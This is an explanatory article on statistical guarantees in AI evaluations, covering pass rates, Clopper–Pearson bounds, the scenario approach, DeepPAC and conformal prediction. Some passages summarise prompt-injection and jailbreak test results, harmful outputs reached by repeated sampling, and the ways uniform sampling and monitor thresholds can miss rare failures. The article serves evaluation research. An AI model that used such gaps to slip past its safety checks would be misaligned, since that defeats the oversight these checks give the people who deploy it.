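# Statistical claims about whole input regions in AI evaluations

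## What a statistical claim about an input region says

Developers usually test an AI model by giving it a set of prompts and measuring the share of acceptable responses, called the pass rate. The pass rate describes only the prompts in the test. A statistical claim about an input region puts an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on how often the model fails over a whole set of possible inputs, most of which nobody has tried. The methods for making such claims come from classical statistics, control engineering and software verification, and researchers now apply them to image classifiers and language models.

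Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model, reports a typical pass rate. Testers gave the model 300 election-related prompts that violate Anthropic's usage policy, and it declined all of them, for a harmless rate of 100%. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 99.33% on the same prompts, which means two failures if each prompt got one response.

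A reader can't work out from either figure how often the model would fail on the next 10,000 prompts of this kind, or even which prompts count as being of this kind. Anthropic modelled the prompts on patterns in real usage, but many different larger sets of prompts fit that description. The number of trials is also hard to recover. The same table lists a refusal rate of 0.17% for Opus 5 on 300 benign prompts, but one refusal in 300 would be 0.33%, so there must have been more responses than prompts.

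### The five parts of a claim

A claim that goes beyond a pass rate has to specify the input region, the input distribution, the failure criterion, the tolerance and the confidence level.

The input region is the set of inputs that the claim is about, such as all images near a given one or all prompts that a template can produce. A language model's input includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) as well as the user's message. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the bare programming interface and to 99.53% on claude.ai, which adds a system prompt. A claim that doesn't specify the system prompt therefore covers quite different systems. So does a claim that doesn't specify the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

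The input distribution gives the probability of each input in the region. Suppose a model fails on 5% of Hindi prompts and on 0.1% of English ones. For the same model and region, the failure probability is 2.55% if half the prompts are in Hindi and about 0.15% if one in a hundred is. The distribution can be the operational profile, which is the mix of demands that specified users actually make. A uniform distribution can be a poor choice, even though it seems neutral. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rejects it for image classifiers because a uniform draw from all possible inputs does not correspond to meaningful images.

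The failure criterion is the rule a grader (a person, a program or another model) uses to decide whether an output is a failure. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test strictly. Many of the responses it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. The same responses would have had a higher pass rate under a more lenient rule. Graders also make mistakes, so the limit applies to the outputs they label as failures, which may differ from the outputs that meet the criterion.

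The tolerance, ε, is the largest failure probability that the claim allows. How small it should be depends on how many queries the model receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If its failure probability is one in a million, it produces an average of one harmful output a day.

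The confidence level, 1 − β, describes the procedure for computing a limit. At 95% confidence, if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed a limit from each, at least 95% of those limits would be true. Any single limit is either true or false, and 95% is not the probability that it is true.

A complete claim might read, "With 95% confidence, when each prompt from this template is equally likely, this grader marks the model's responses at these settings as harmful at most 1% of the time."

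### From a sample to an upper limit

The standard calculation needs an i.i.d. sample: the testers draw every input from the same input distribution, and no draw influences another. Let p be the unknown failure probability and n the number of inputs. By independence, one particular sequence of results with k failures has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). There are C(n, k) such sequences, the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The number of failures, K, therefore follows the binomial distribution:

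Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose the test produced x failures. If p were large, so few failures would be improbable, and testers can rule out values of p on that ground. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures has dropped to β:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = β, with the sum running from k = 0 to x

The probability that this limit is wrong, meaning below the true p, is less than β. The probability of x or fewer failures falls as p rises, so the limit is below the true p only when the observed count is so low that, under the true p, a count that low or lower has probability less than β. All such counts together have probability less than β.

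A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits β equally between the two ends, and its lower limit comes from a matching equation for x or more failures. Because failures come in whole numbers, the chance of error is usually somewhat below β, and the interval is wider than it needs to be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small evaluations, describes the method as exact but often conservative.

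With no failures, the sum has the single term (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to β gives an upper limit of 1 − β^(1/n), or 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. If the 300 election prompts were an i.i.d. sample from some stated distribution, Opus 5's lack of failures would support a limit of 0.99%. (Extra responses per prompt don't invalidate this limit, since picking any one response for each prompt still gives 300 passes in 300.) One failure would have raised the limit to 1.57%, and two to 2.08%.

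Read the other way round, the formula gives the number of consecutive passes that a chosen tolerance demands.

| Tolerance ε | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

For small ε, the required number of prompts is close to ln(1/β)/ε, or roughly 3/ε at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more prompts, while each tenfold cut in the tolerance ε requires ten times as many. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the difficulty as an estimation problem. When the failure probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n prompts almost always contains no failures, so the result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one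 of 10⁻²⁰.

Published zero-failure limits use different conventions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 passes, this gives 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided form. The difference is harmless as long as the reader knows which form was used.

The familiar "plus or minus" interval from the normal approximation is a worse problem. Its half-width is 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate, and this is zero when r is 0 or 1. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in Markdown written by language models, gives the example of a 100% rate on 180 prompts, where the normal interval shrinks to a point, "asserting certainty". Bootstrap intervals, which testers get by resampling their own results, also shrink to a point when a sample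 has no failures, because there are none to resample. For example, the table of over-refusals in the Fable 5.1 system card lists rates such as 0.01% (± 0.01%) alongside 0% with no interval.

Some similar-looking guarantees require many more samples. Li and colleagues want an estimate that lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Their ε is therefore a margin of error, and by Hoeffding's inequality the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε². A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples, whereas a clean run of 299 is enough to support "at most 1%". The larger sample provides a guarantee that holds whatever the true rate is, including rates near 50%, where results vary most.

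All of this arithmetic depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which many evaluations do not satisfy. For a test of malicious requests to its coding agent, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each. Had every run passed, a tester who treated the 610 runs as independent draws would have reported a limit of 0.49%. But if the model treated each prompt the same way every time, the repeat runs would add no information, and the correct limit for new prompts would be 4.8%. LatentMD comes closer to satisfying the assumption, since a random seed selects its 180 prompts from a larger pool. The region is then that pool, and inferences about it rest on a random sample.

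### Random prompts and random responses

Unlike most image classifiers, a language model ordinarily picks its outputs at random, token by token, so it may pass on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt. Angell and colleagues therefore separate the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs the model generates for each input.

Let q(x) be the probability that a random response to prompt x is a failure. "Failure rate" can then mean either of two quantities. The first is P, the probability of failure over prompts and responses together, which is the average of q(x) under the input distribution. The second is S(t), the share of prompts for which q(x) exceeds a threshold t. A tester who draws each prompt independently from the input distribution and takes one response to it gets i.i.d. trials with failure probability P, so the Clopper–Pearson limit from such a test is a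 limit on P.

Very different models can have the same P. If P is 1%, one prompt in a hundred might fail every time, or every prompt might fail one time in a hundred. If each user sends a single prompt once, nobody can tell the difference. If each user sends one prompt a hundred times, 1% of users see at least one failure with the first model, compared with 63% with the second.

The two quantities can differ widely in practice. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success. Both figures accurately summarize the same set of runs, but neither extends to a wider region because the attacker had trained on these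 scenarios.

Angell and colleagues found a wider gap by simply repeating queries. They gave five open models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per query, choosing the most probable token at each step, 1.6% of queries got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random responses per query, 74.0% got at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started from 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models with the same single-response result can differ under repetition. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses on average has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries, so the 74.0% is a rough gauge of S(t) at t = 0.0001 but not an estimate of P.

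The two quantities constrain each other. Prompts above the threshold contribute more than t × S(t) to the average, so S(t) can be at most P/t. To show that no more than 1% of prompts have a failure probability above 1%, it is enough to show that P is at most 0.01%, and 29,956 passes on fresh prompts, with one response each, would do that. Alternatively, an evaluator can test each prompt repeatedly. With 299 responses per prompt and no failures, 314 prompts suffice, but the total rises to almost 94,000 responses. Repetition helps when new prompts are scarce, or when P is too high for a run without failures. For example, a model that fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt satisfies the claim about S(t), but it would almost certainly fail at least once in 29,956 trials.

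Li and colleagues use this two-level structure for image classifiers, with random perturbations of an image in place of random responses. Their cumulative robustness curve plots, for every t, the share of images whose failure probability is at most t. The curve is more informative than any single number because readers can choose the threshold afterwards. For a deterministic model without perturbations, the two levels are no longer distinct. Wu and Hilton study language models that always output the most probable token, so q(x) is either 0 or 1, and P is the share of prompts that fail.

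A statistical claim can concern a single prompt, a fixed bank of prompts, or the population from which prompts come. Often the bank is fixed. If a tester runs it once, only the responses are random, and each trial has its own failure probability. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) shows that two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals at any confidence level of 50% or more still cover the average of these probabilities. One-sided limits do not always do so, although several published papers had assumed that they did. A one-sided limit is still valid when no trial fails, because for a given average, the chance that every trial passes is greatest when all the probabilities are equal, as the formula assumes. The resulting claim can be sound, but it applies only to that bank and not to prompts written later.

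### Claims about every input

A worst-case claim is that no input in the region leads to a failure. Local robustness, as Li and colleagues define it, is a worst-case claim that the classifier behaves correctly on every image within a given distance of a given one. Such claims don't involve an input distribution, a tolerance or a confidence level. Random testing cannot establish them unless it happens to cover every input in the region, because any untested input might fail. Some measures combine the worst-case and statistical forms. For example, Li and colleagues define a robustness risk as the probability that a randomly drawn image has at least one failing image in its neighbourhood, which is worst-case within each neighbourhood and statistical across them.

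A single failing prompt refutes the worst-case claim, but its effect on a statistical claim depends on the prompt's weight. If a template produces ten million equally likely prompts, one that fails every time adds one ten-millionth to P, and it would take 100,000 such prompts for P to reach 1%. A failing prompt that turns up in the random sample raises the upper limit on P, but one that a red team finds by deliberate search is not part of the sample and leaves that limit unchanged.

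For models that sample their responses, the strict worst-case claim is usually false. Unless the sampling settings cut off improbable tokens, every string of tokens has a positive probability, including harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues tested a single prompt that asks Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and graded the responses against a short list of chemical names. At temperature 0.8, with the model restricted to its ten most probable tokens at each step, random sampling produced no failures, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 4.9%. The researchers then searched the tree of possible responses for harmful branches and added up their exact probabilities, which proved that the failure probability is at least 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. This disproves the claim that the prompt never fails, but is consistent with the claim that it fails at most 4.9% of the time. A more useful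 requirement for such models is that the failure probability q(x) stay below a small threshold for every prompt x in the region. That is still a worst-case claim over prompts, and random sampling still can't establish it.

The low weight of a bad prompt is reassuring only while people's prompts follow the stated distribution P. Someone who finds the prompt can send it repeatedly, and the failure probability is then q(x) for that prompt x, regardless of P. One reason Wu and Hilton give for caring about very rare failures is that a shift in the distribution can make them much more likely, especially when an adversary chooses the shift, as with jailbreaks.

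## The scenario approach: bounding a classifier's behaviour near one image

An engineer who designs a controller rarely knows the exact properties of the machine it will run. Robust control therefore requires the controller to work for every machine in a stated set. The engineer chooses d numbers, called decision variables, that minimise an objective function subject to one constraint for each machine in the set. Since the machine's parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many constraints. Such problems are often intractable even when every constraint is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

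Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, proposed drawing N of the constraints at random and ignoring the rest. They applied the idea to controllers in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). The reduced problem is called a scenario program, and standard software can solve it. Its solution satisfies all N sampled constraints but may violate others. The violation probability, V, is the chance that the solution violates a new constraint drawn from the same distribution.

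V is a failure probability, but a zero-failure Clopper–Pearson limit does not generally apply to it, because that limit assumes the system was fixed before the testers drew their sample. Here the software picked the design because it passes all N cases, so those passes are weaker evidence of a low V than they would be for a system fixed in advance.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, describe a noise compensator for a system with four uncertain coefficients. The program chooses three variables, the compensator's two settings and a ceiling on the output's variance, to make that ceiling as low as possible. With 5,206 randomly drawn systems, the lowest ceiling was 1.16. The theory gives a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that the variance exceeds 1.16 in at most 1% of systems. On the nominal system, the compensator does worse than one designed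 for that system alone, because it also has to handle the others.

### How much the fitting costs

The theory works because only a few of the samples determine the solution. A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution, and these constraints form the support set. In a convex program with d variables, the support set has at most d members, however large N is. The other samples, at least N − d of them, work like tests that the solution happened to pass.

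In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, made this precise:

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1

If the right-hand side is at most β, the claim "V is at most ε" has confidence 1 − β. The proof starts with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Any d of the N samples may form the support set, which gives C(N, d) possibilities. If the solution computed from those d samples alone has violation probability v, it satisfies the constraints from all the other N − d samples with probability (1 − v)^(N − d). Campi and Garatti show that v itself must follow the distribution Pr(v ≤ a) = a^d for every such problem. Integrating over all v above ε yields the sum, which is exactly the probability that V exceeds ε for these problems and an upper bound on that probability for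 other convex problems.

This sum also defines the Clopper–Pearson limit, with the number of failures in place of d − 1. A design with d fitted variables and no violations in the sample therefore gets the same limit as a fixed system that failed d − 1 of its N tests.

*Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) uses a medical example to show how adding a variable weakens the guarantee. The example predicts the severity of a disease from the result of a cheap test, using the narrowest straight band that contains the data for 100 patients. The band has three variables: slope, height and width. The chance that more than 11% of new patients fall outside it is 0.08%. Allowing the band to curve adds a fourth variable and raises that chance to 0.34%. In two simulations with very different patient populations, V, the probability that a new patient falls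 outside the band, had the same distribution, even though a straight band suited one population well and the other badly. The guarantee still holds when the model is a poor choice, but the band is wider.

Solving the binomial sum for N takes a computer. A simpler sufficient condition is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, tightened the bound by replacing the factor 2 with e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and d with d − 1. The table compares the sample sizes for a tolerance of 1%.

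| Condition | d = 1, β = 0.001 | d = 10, β = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum | 688 | 2,942 |
| Alamo and colleagues | 1,093 | 3,246 |
| Simpler formula | 1,582 | 4,303 |

As with plain pass rates, raising the confidence takes few extra samples, but shrinking the tolerance takes many. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* that, even with one variable, the simpler formula gives 7,992 samples for a tolerance of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The exact figure is 2,995. They reduce the number to 969 by tightening the constraints before solving, but this requires knowing how fast the tails of the distribution fall off, and the supporting theorem holds only in the limit of very small ε.

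### One variable: the worst score in a sample

The case d = 1 is the most useful for AI evaluation. Suppose a fixed rule gives every input a score, where higher is worse, and a tester wants a threshold that the scores of new inputs will seldom exceed. The scenario program finds the smallest λ that is at least as large as all N sampled scores. Its solution is the highest score in the sample, and V is the probability that a new input scores higher.

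The bound reduces to (1 − ε)^N, and one can check it directly for scores that vary continuously. Take the level that exactly a share ε of inputs exceed. The highest sampled score lies below this level only if all N inputs do, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 this requires 688 samples, whereas the simpler formula gives 1,582. (Conformal prediction arrives at the same threshold by another route.)

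A single outlier can raise the highest score a lot, so a tester may prefer to discard the r worst samples and use the highest remaining score. With one variable, the sum then runs from 0 to r, just as it would for a fixed system that failed r tests. Discarding the single worst score raises the requirement from 688 samples to 920.

With more variables, discarding samples weakens the guarantee more, because the tester can choose which samples to drop after seeing how each choice would improve the solution. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the guarantee to this case. The sum runs up to r + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(r + d − 1, r). Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, observe that the existing bound is not tight. They analyse a stepwise scheme that solves a program, removes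 the samples that determine its solution (and possibly some others), and solves again.

It is also possible to set the bound after seeing the solution. Many programs have far fewer support constraints than variables, and for them a bound based on d is pessimistic. In Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, the user solves the program, counts the support constraints, k, and only then reads off the limit on V. That limit is 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

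(β/(N + 1)) Σ C(m, k) t^(m − k) = C(N, k) t^(N − k), with the sum running from m = k to N

Their example is the smallest sphere containing 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, which has d = 101 variables (the centre and the radius). At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the bound based on d allows up to 15.17% of new points to fall outside the sphere. Only 28 of the points determined the sphere they computed, and the wait-and-judge limit for k = 28 is 6.71%. The true share of new points falling outside was 3.67%, which they could calculate because they had generated the points.

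Replacing d with 28 in the older bound would give 5.97%, but this is invalid because k varies with the sample, and finding 28 support constraints in one sample doesn't mean the problem can never produce more. The correction is small. Campi, Carè and Garatti's survey explains a later version of the result that doesn't require convexity. This version replaces k with the size of the smallest subsample that would give the same solution, which can exceed d in a non-convex problem.

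### DeepPAC: a simple model of a network around one image

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, applied scenario programs to image classifiers. Their tool, DeepPAC, is named after "probably approximately correct", the usual term for a guarantee with both a tolerance and a confidence level. The input region is a ball around one image, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, the radius. This ball is geometrically a cube, and the input distribution is uniform over it.

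A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. For every wrong class, let Δ be its score minus the score of the correct class. The classifier is right as long as every Δ is negative. DeepPAC draws random images from the ball and records their Δ values. It then fits an affine model (a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values) to each Δ, choosing the coefficients to minimise a margin λ, subject to the model being within λ of the network on every sampled image. This is a scenario program whose variables are the coefficients and λ. The constraints are linear in those variables however complicated the network is, so the theory applies to any architecture, and the tester needs only the network's outputs.

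The last step is to check the affine model over the entire ball, without sampling. A weighted sum is highest at the corner where every pixel with a positive weight is as bright as the ball allows and every other pixel is as dark as it allows. If the model's value there plus λ is negative for every wrong class, DeepPAC labels the network "PAC-model robust" on this ball.

The paper works through a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The fitted model has three coefficients and a margin, so d = 4, and the simpler formula gives 2,182 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. The model is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with a margin of 9.82. Its maximum is −10.51, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding the margin gives −0.69, which is below zero, so the network passes.

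For real images, d is very large. An MNIST handwritten digit has 784 pixels and nine wrong classes, which makes 7,065 coefficients. At the same ε and β, the formula would require about 1.4 million samples. Even with the tolerance relaxed to 40%, the linear program ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

DeepPAC gets around this mainly by separating the fitting from the guarantee. It fits the model for each class separately, then fixes all the coefficients and draws fresh images to determine λ. λ is the only variable left, and its value is the largest error in the fresh sample. Because d is now 1, 1,582 images are enough by the simpler formula (and 688 by the exact one), regardless of the number of pixels. The coefficients can come from any procedure, including ordinary regression, because a bad fit only makes λ larger.

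DeepPAC also refits a limited number of important coefficients. It identifies the largest ones from a preliminary sample, then uses a second sample to adjust them while the others stay fixed. With 8,000 images in the second sample, the formula allows 32 adjustable coefficients. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, blocks of neighbouring pixels initially share a coefficient, and the tool repeatedly splits the most important blocks. Each image required 121,600 samples, including 120,000 for six rounds of splitting.

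### The experiments

Li, Sun and colleagues tested DeepPAC on 20 networks: twelve for MNIST digits, six for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and two for ImageNet. On the MNIST networks they searched for the largest radius, in steps of one brightness level out of 255, at which the network still passed each tool's robustness check. ERAN, a formal verification tool, gave a lower limit on the true radius, because its proofs cover every image in the ball. The PGD attack, which follows the network's gradients towards misclassified images, gave an upper limit. They compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, a statistical tool that tests directly whether the misclassified share of the ball is below ε. Both used ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001.

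PROVERO's radius was above 100 in most cases and larger than the radius at which PGD had found a misclassified image. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between the limits from ERAN and PGD. DeepPAC also ranked the networks plausibly, since for 21 of 25 images it found a larger radius on a convolutional network trained to resist attacks than on one that was not.

The pattern was similar on 100 CIFAR-10 images and three networks. ERAN could prove little at a radius of 4 or more, while the share of images that PROVERO classified as robust hardly changed as the radius grew from 2 to 8. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4 and ten classes, DeepPAC certified 30 of 50 images for one network and 29 for the other, in under half an hour per image. PGD found a misclassified variant of only one image per network, which left about 20 undecided for each. PROVERO's published ImageNet runs, which used different networks,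 needed more than 720,000 samples per image.

PROVERO makes a statistical claim, that at most 1% of the ball is misclassified. Li, Sun and colleagues judged it by a worst-case quantity, the largest radius within which no image is misclassified, so their results don't show that PROVERO was wrong. DeepPAC did much better by that standard, but it gives no worst-case guarantee either. A radius between the two limits may still be larger than the true one.

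### Where random points in the ball do not go

Both tools sample uniformly from the ball, and adversarial images can take up almost none of its volume. For example, suppose Δ is exactly affine in the 784 pixels, with weights of equal size, and let R be the largest radius at which no image is misclassified. An attacker who moves every pixel slightly more than R in the harmful direction succeeds. In a random draw, about half the pixels move the other way and the effects largely cancel. In a ball of radius 2R, Hoeffding's inequality puts the misclassified share below 10⁻⁴², and the share doesn't reach 1% until the radius is about 21R. A tool that tests only for a 1% share would therefore report a radius about twenty times larger than the worst-case standard allows, which fits PROVERO's results.

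DeepPAC would get this case right, because its affine model would match the network exactly and the check at the corner would find the attack. But this result depends on the assumption that the network stays close to affine all the way to the corners, and the random sample contains no images near the corner that matters. For the network itself, the statistical guarantee is the same as PROVERO's, that at most a share ε of the ball is misclassified. A network that follows the affine model almost everywhere but departs from it near one corner would still pass.

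An experiment on larger CIFAR-10 networks supports the same conclusion. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1, or β from 0.001 to 0.1, changed DeepPAC's radius by at most one brightness level. The researchers take this as a sign that the affine model fits well. The result also suggests that the radius depends mainly on the fit and very little on the tolerance in the formal claim.

The fitted model also helps find failures. Li, Sun and colleagues ran DeepPAC on Baidu's image-recognition service, which returns only labels and scores. The check failed for a photograph of a dandelion at a radius of 5. They then submitted the image at the corner where the affine model peaked, and the service labelled it "sky".

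In 784 dimensions, a ball with half the radius contains only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the full ball's volume, roughly one part in 10²³⁶, so uniform sampling will almost never test the images closest to the original. A 1% limit on failures in the full ball could still hold even if all of those images failed. Searching for the "largest robust radius" relies on the assumption that a network that passes at one radius would also pass at every smaller one, which the sampling guarantee doesn't establish.

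The theory doesn't require a uniform distribution. According to Campi, Garatti and Prandini, the probabilities in a scenario program may describe how likely the cases are or merely how much importance the user gives them. DeepPAC uses a uniform distribution by convention. One advantage is that the tester generates the images, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. A uniform distribution would also suit a claim about independent noise in each pixel. But a change of lighting moves many pixels together, and an attacker chooses the direction of every pixel, so a 1% limit under the uniform distribution doesn't imply a 1% limit in either case.

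### What followed

DeepPAC (2021) was tested on networks with up to 58 million parameters. *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to models that predict where pedestrians will walk, an important task for self-driving cars. The inputs are past positions, with two coordinates per time step for each person, so d is far smaller than for images. The models' predictions are partly random, so the tool samples the outputs as well as the perturbed inputs. It uses an affine model to approximate the distance between the predicted path and a reference path, and checks whether that distance can exceed a safety limit. In tests on four prediction models, each analysis took seconds, and PGD found no counterexample in any case that the tool had certified. This is evidence that the affine approximation works for such models, but PGD may have missed counterexamples.

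In their 2024 work on global robustness, Li, Zhao and colleagues went beyond a single ball. They object that a ball may contain meaningless images or cross into another class, and that a real adversary need not stay inside it. They draw the central images from a generative program for each class, so the claim covers a population of recognisable images. They still use a ball around each image, but estimate the failure probability with methods designed for rare events.

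## Conformal prediction: calibrated thresholds for language-model outputs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from a sample of scores so that new scores rarely exceed it. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing it in the late 1990s to put reliable margins around a machine-learning model's predictions. Researchers now use it to decide which claims in a language model's answer to keep, and use closely related methods to choose a system prompt.

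The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a model that the tester has already fixed and a rule that gives each case a nonconformity score, a number saying how unusual or bad the case is. For a model that predicts a quantity, the score might be the size of its error. The tester scores m fresh cases, known as the calibration sample, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score of rank

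p = ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉

where δ is the probability of exceeding the threshold that the tester will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof that a new score exceeds this threshold with probability at most δ assumes exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. An i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, and so are prompts that a tester takes one by one from a shuffled pool, even though these are not independent. If there are no ties among the new score and the m calibration scores, the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted list, because every order is equally likely. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top m + 1 − p places. There are at most δ(m + 1) of these, so the probability is at most δ.

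The threshold is valid regardless of how good the model or the score is, but a poor score may make it useless. When δ is below 1/(m + 1), the formula gives a rank higher than m, and the only valid threshold is infinite. A finite threshold at δ = 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration cases.

### Average coverage and coverage for one sample

With m = 99 calibration scores and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Ten of the 100 possible places for a new score among them lie above the threshold, so the new score falls at or below it with probability 90%. This probability is called marginal coverage because it averages over both the calibration sample and the new case.

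A tester has only one calibration sample, and its 90th score may be unusually low or high. If scores vary continuously, the threshold's coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, regardless of how the scores are distributed, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Only about 54% of calibration samples give coverage of 90% or more. A larger sample narrows the spread (with m = 999 the standard deviation is about 0.9 points), but the chance of reaching 90% stays close to a half because coverage under this rule is set to average about 90% across samples.

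Calibration-conditional coverage is a guarantee about the particular calibration sample drawn. It has the same form as a Clopper–Pearson limit, guaranteeing with confidence 1 − β that new scores exceed the threshold with probability at most ε. If r of the m calibration scores lie above the threshold, β is the binomial probability of r or fewer failures in m trials at failure probability ε.

| Threshold (of 99 scores) | Average probability of exceeding it | Confidence that the probability is at most 10% |
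|---|---|---|
| 90th | 10% | 54% |
| 94th | 6% | 93.9% |
| 95th | 5% | 97.5% |
| 99th (highest) | 1% | 99.997% |

To claim "at most 10%" with 95% confidence, the tester has to move up from the 90th score to the 95th, because the 90th supports only "at most 15.3%" at that confidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same choice for monitors that raise an alarm when a language model's output looks unsafe. Control with high confidence gives a more conservative threshold and typically requires more calibration data, so it suits cases where even a single violation would be serious.

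### The same threshold as a scenario program

The table's last row is the one-variable scenario program without discards. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos proved in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) that the other rows are the same program after it discards the r highest scores, one at a time. The program's solution is the score of rank m − r. Setting r = m − ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉ makes this score the conformal threshold, and r is 9 in the example.

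Here the violation probability V is the chance that a new score exceeds the solution. Discarding generally gives only a bound on V, but the binomial formula is exact for this program because a single score determines the solution at every stage and each discarded score lies above all later solutions. V therefore follows a Beta(r + 1, m − r) distribution, which gives the calibration-conditional guarantee behind the table. The mean of V over all calibration samples is (r + 1)/(m + 1). It equals the probability, over the sample and the new case together, that the new score exceeds the threshold. With r chosen as above, this mean is ⌊δ(m + 1)⌋/(m + 1), which is at most δ. This bound on the mean of V is the marginal guarantee, while the calibration-conditional guarantee uses the full distribution of V.

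O'Sullivan and colleagues compare the exact formula with a published shortcut that raises the quantile by √(ln(1/β)/(2m)). For 99 cases, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, the shortcut requires a quantile above 100% and so gives no threshold, whereas the exact formula sets the threshold at the 95th score.

They also work in the other direction, using conformal prediction to prove the known limit of d/(m + 1) on the average of V for scenario programs with d variables that always have exactly d support constraints. Each case's nonconformity score is its constraint value at the solution.

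Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends that direction to algorithms that discard cases. If an algorithm discards r of its m cases and at most ζ of the others determine its decision, a new case violates the decision with probability at most (r + ζ)/(m + 1). The proof adds a violating case to the sample and runs the algorithm again. If the algorithm keeps the new case, its decision must now satisfy that case, so the decision changes and the new case helps determine it. The new case is therefore either discarded or one of those that determine the decision. At most r + ζ of the m + 1 cases fall into these two groups, and by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of the m + 1.

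The argument works without convexity but requires stability, meaning that removing a case the algorithm neither discarded nor needed must leave the decision unchanged. A search for the r cases whose removal helps most can break this condition, because removing one more case may change which r are best to discard. For three variables and nine discards out of 999 cases, Calafiore's limit is 1.2%, while the limit that O'Sullivan and colleagues state for general discarding is 66%. The 1.2% limit applies only to the average of V and gives no confidence level for the sample actually drawn.

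A second result in the same paper combines several thresholds into one guarantee. Its tolerance is the sum of the individual tolerances, and its chance of error is the sum of the individual chances of error, however the scores depend on one another. If a chatbot has one threshold for toxicity and another for private data, each with a tolerance of 5% at 97.5% confidence, then with 95% confidence a new response exceeds at least one threshold no more than 10% of the time. *MultiRisk* (2025) addresses a related problem for language models by choosing a sequence of thresholds that keeps several risks within their limits at once.

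### Conformal factuality: deleting doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied split conformal prediction to open-ended answers. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. The method scores each claim by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain it. It deletes every claim whose count is below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a shorter answer.

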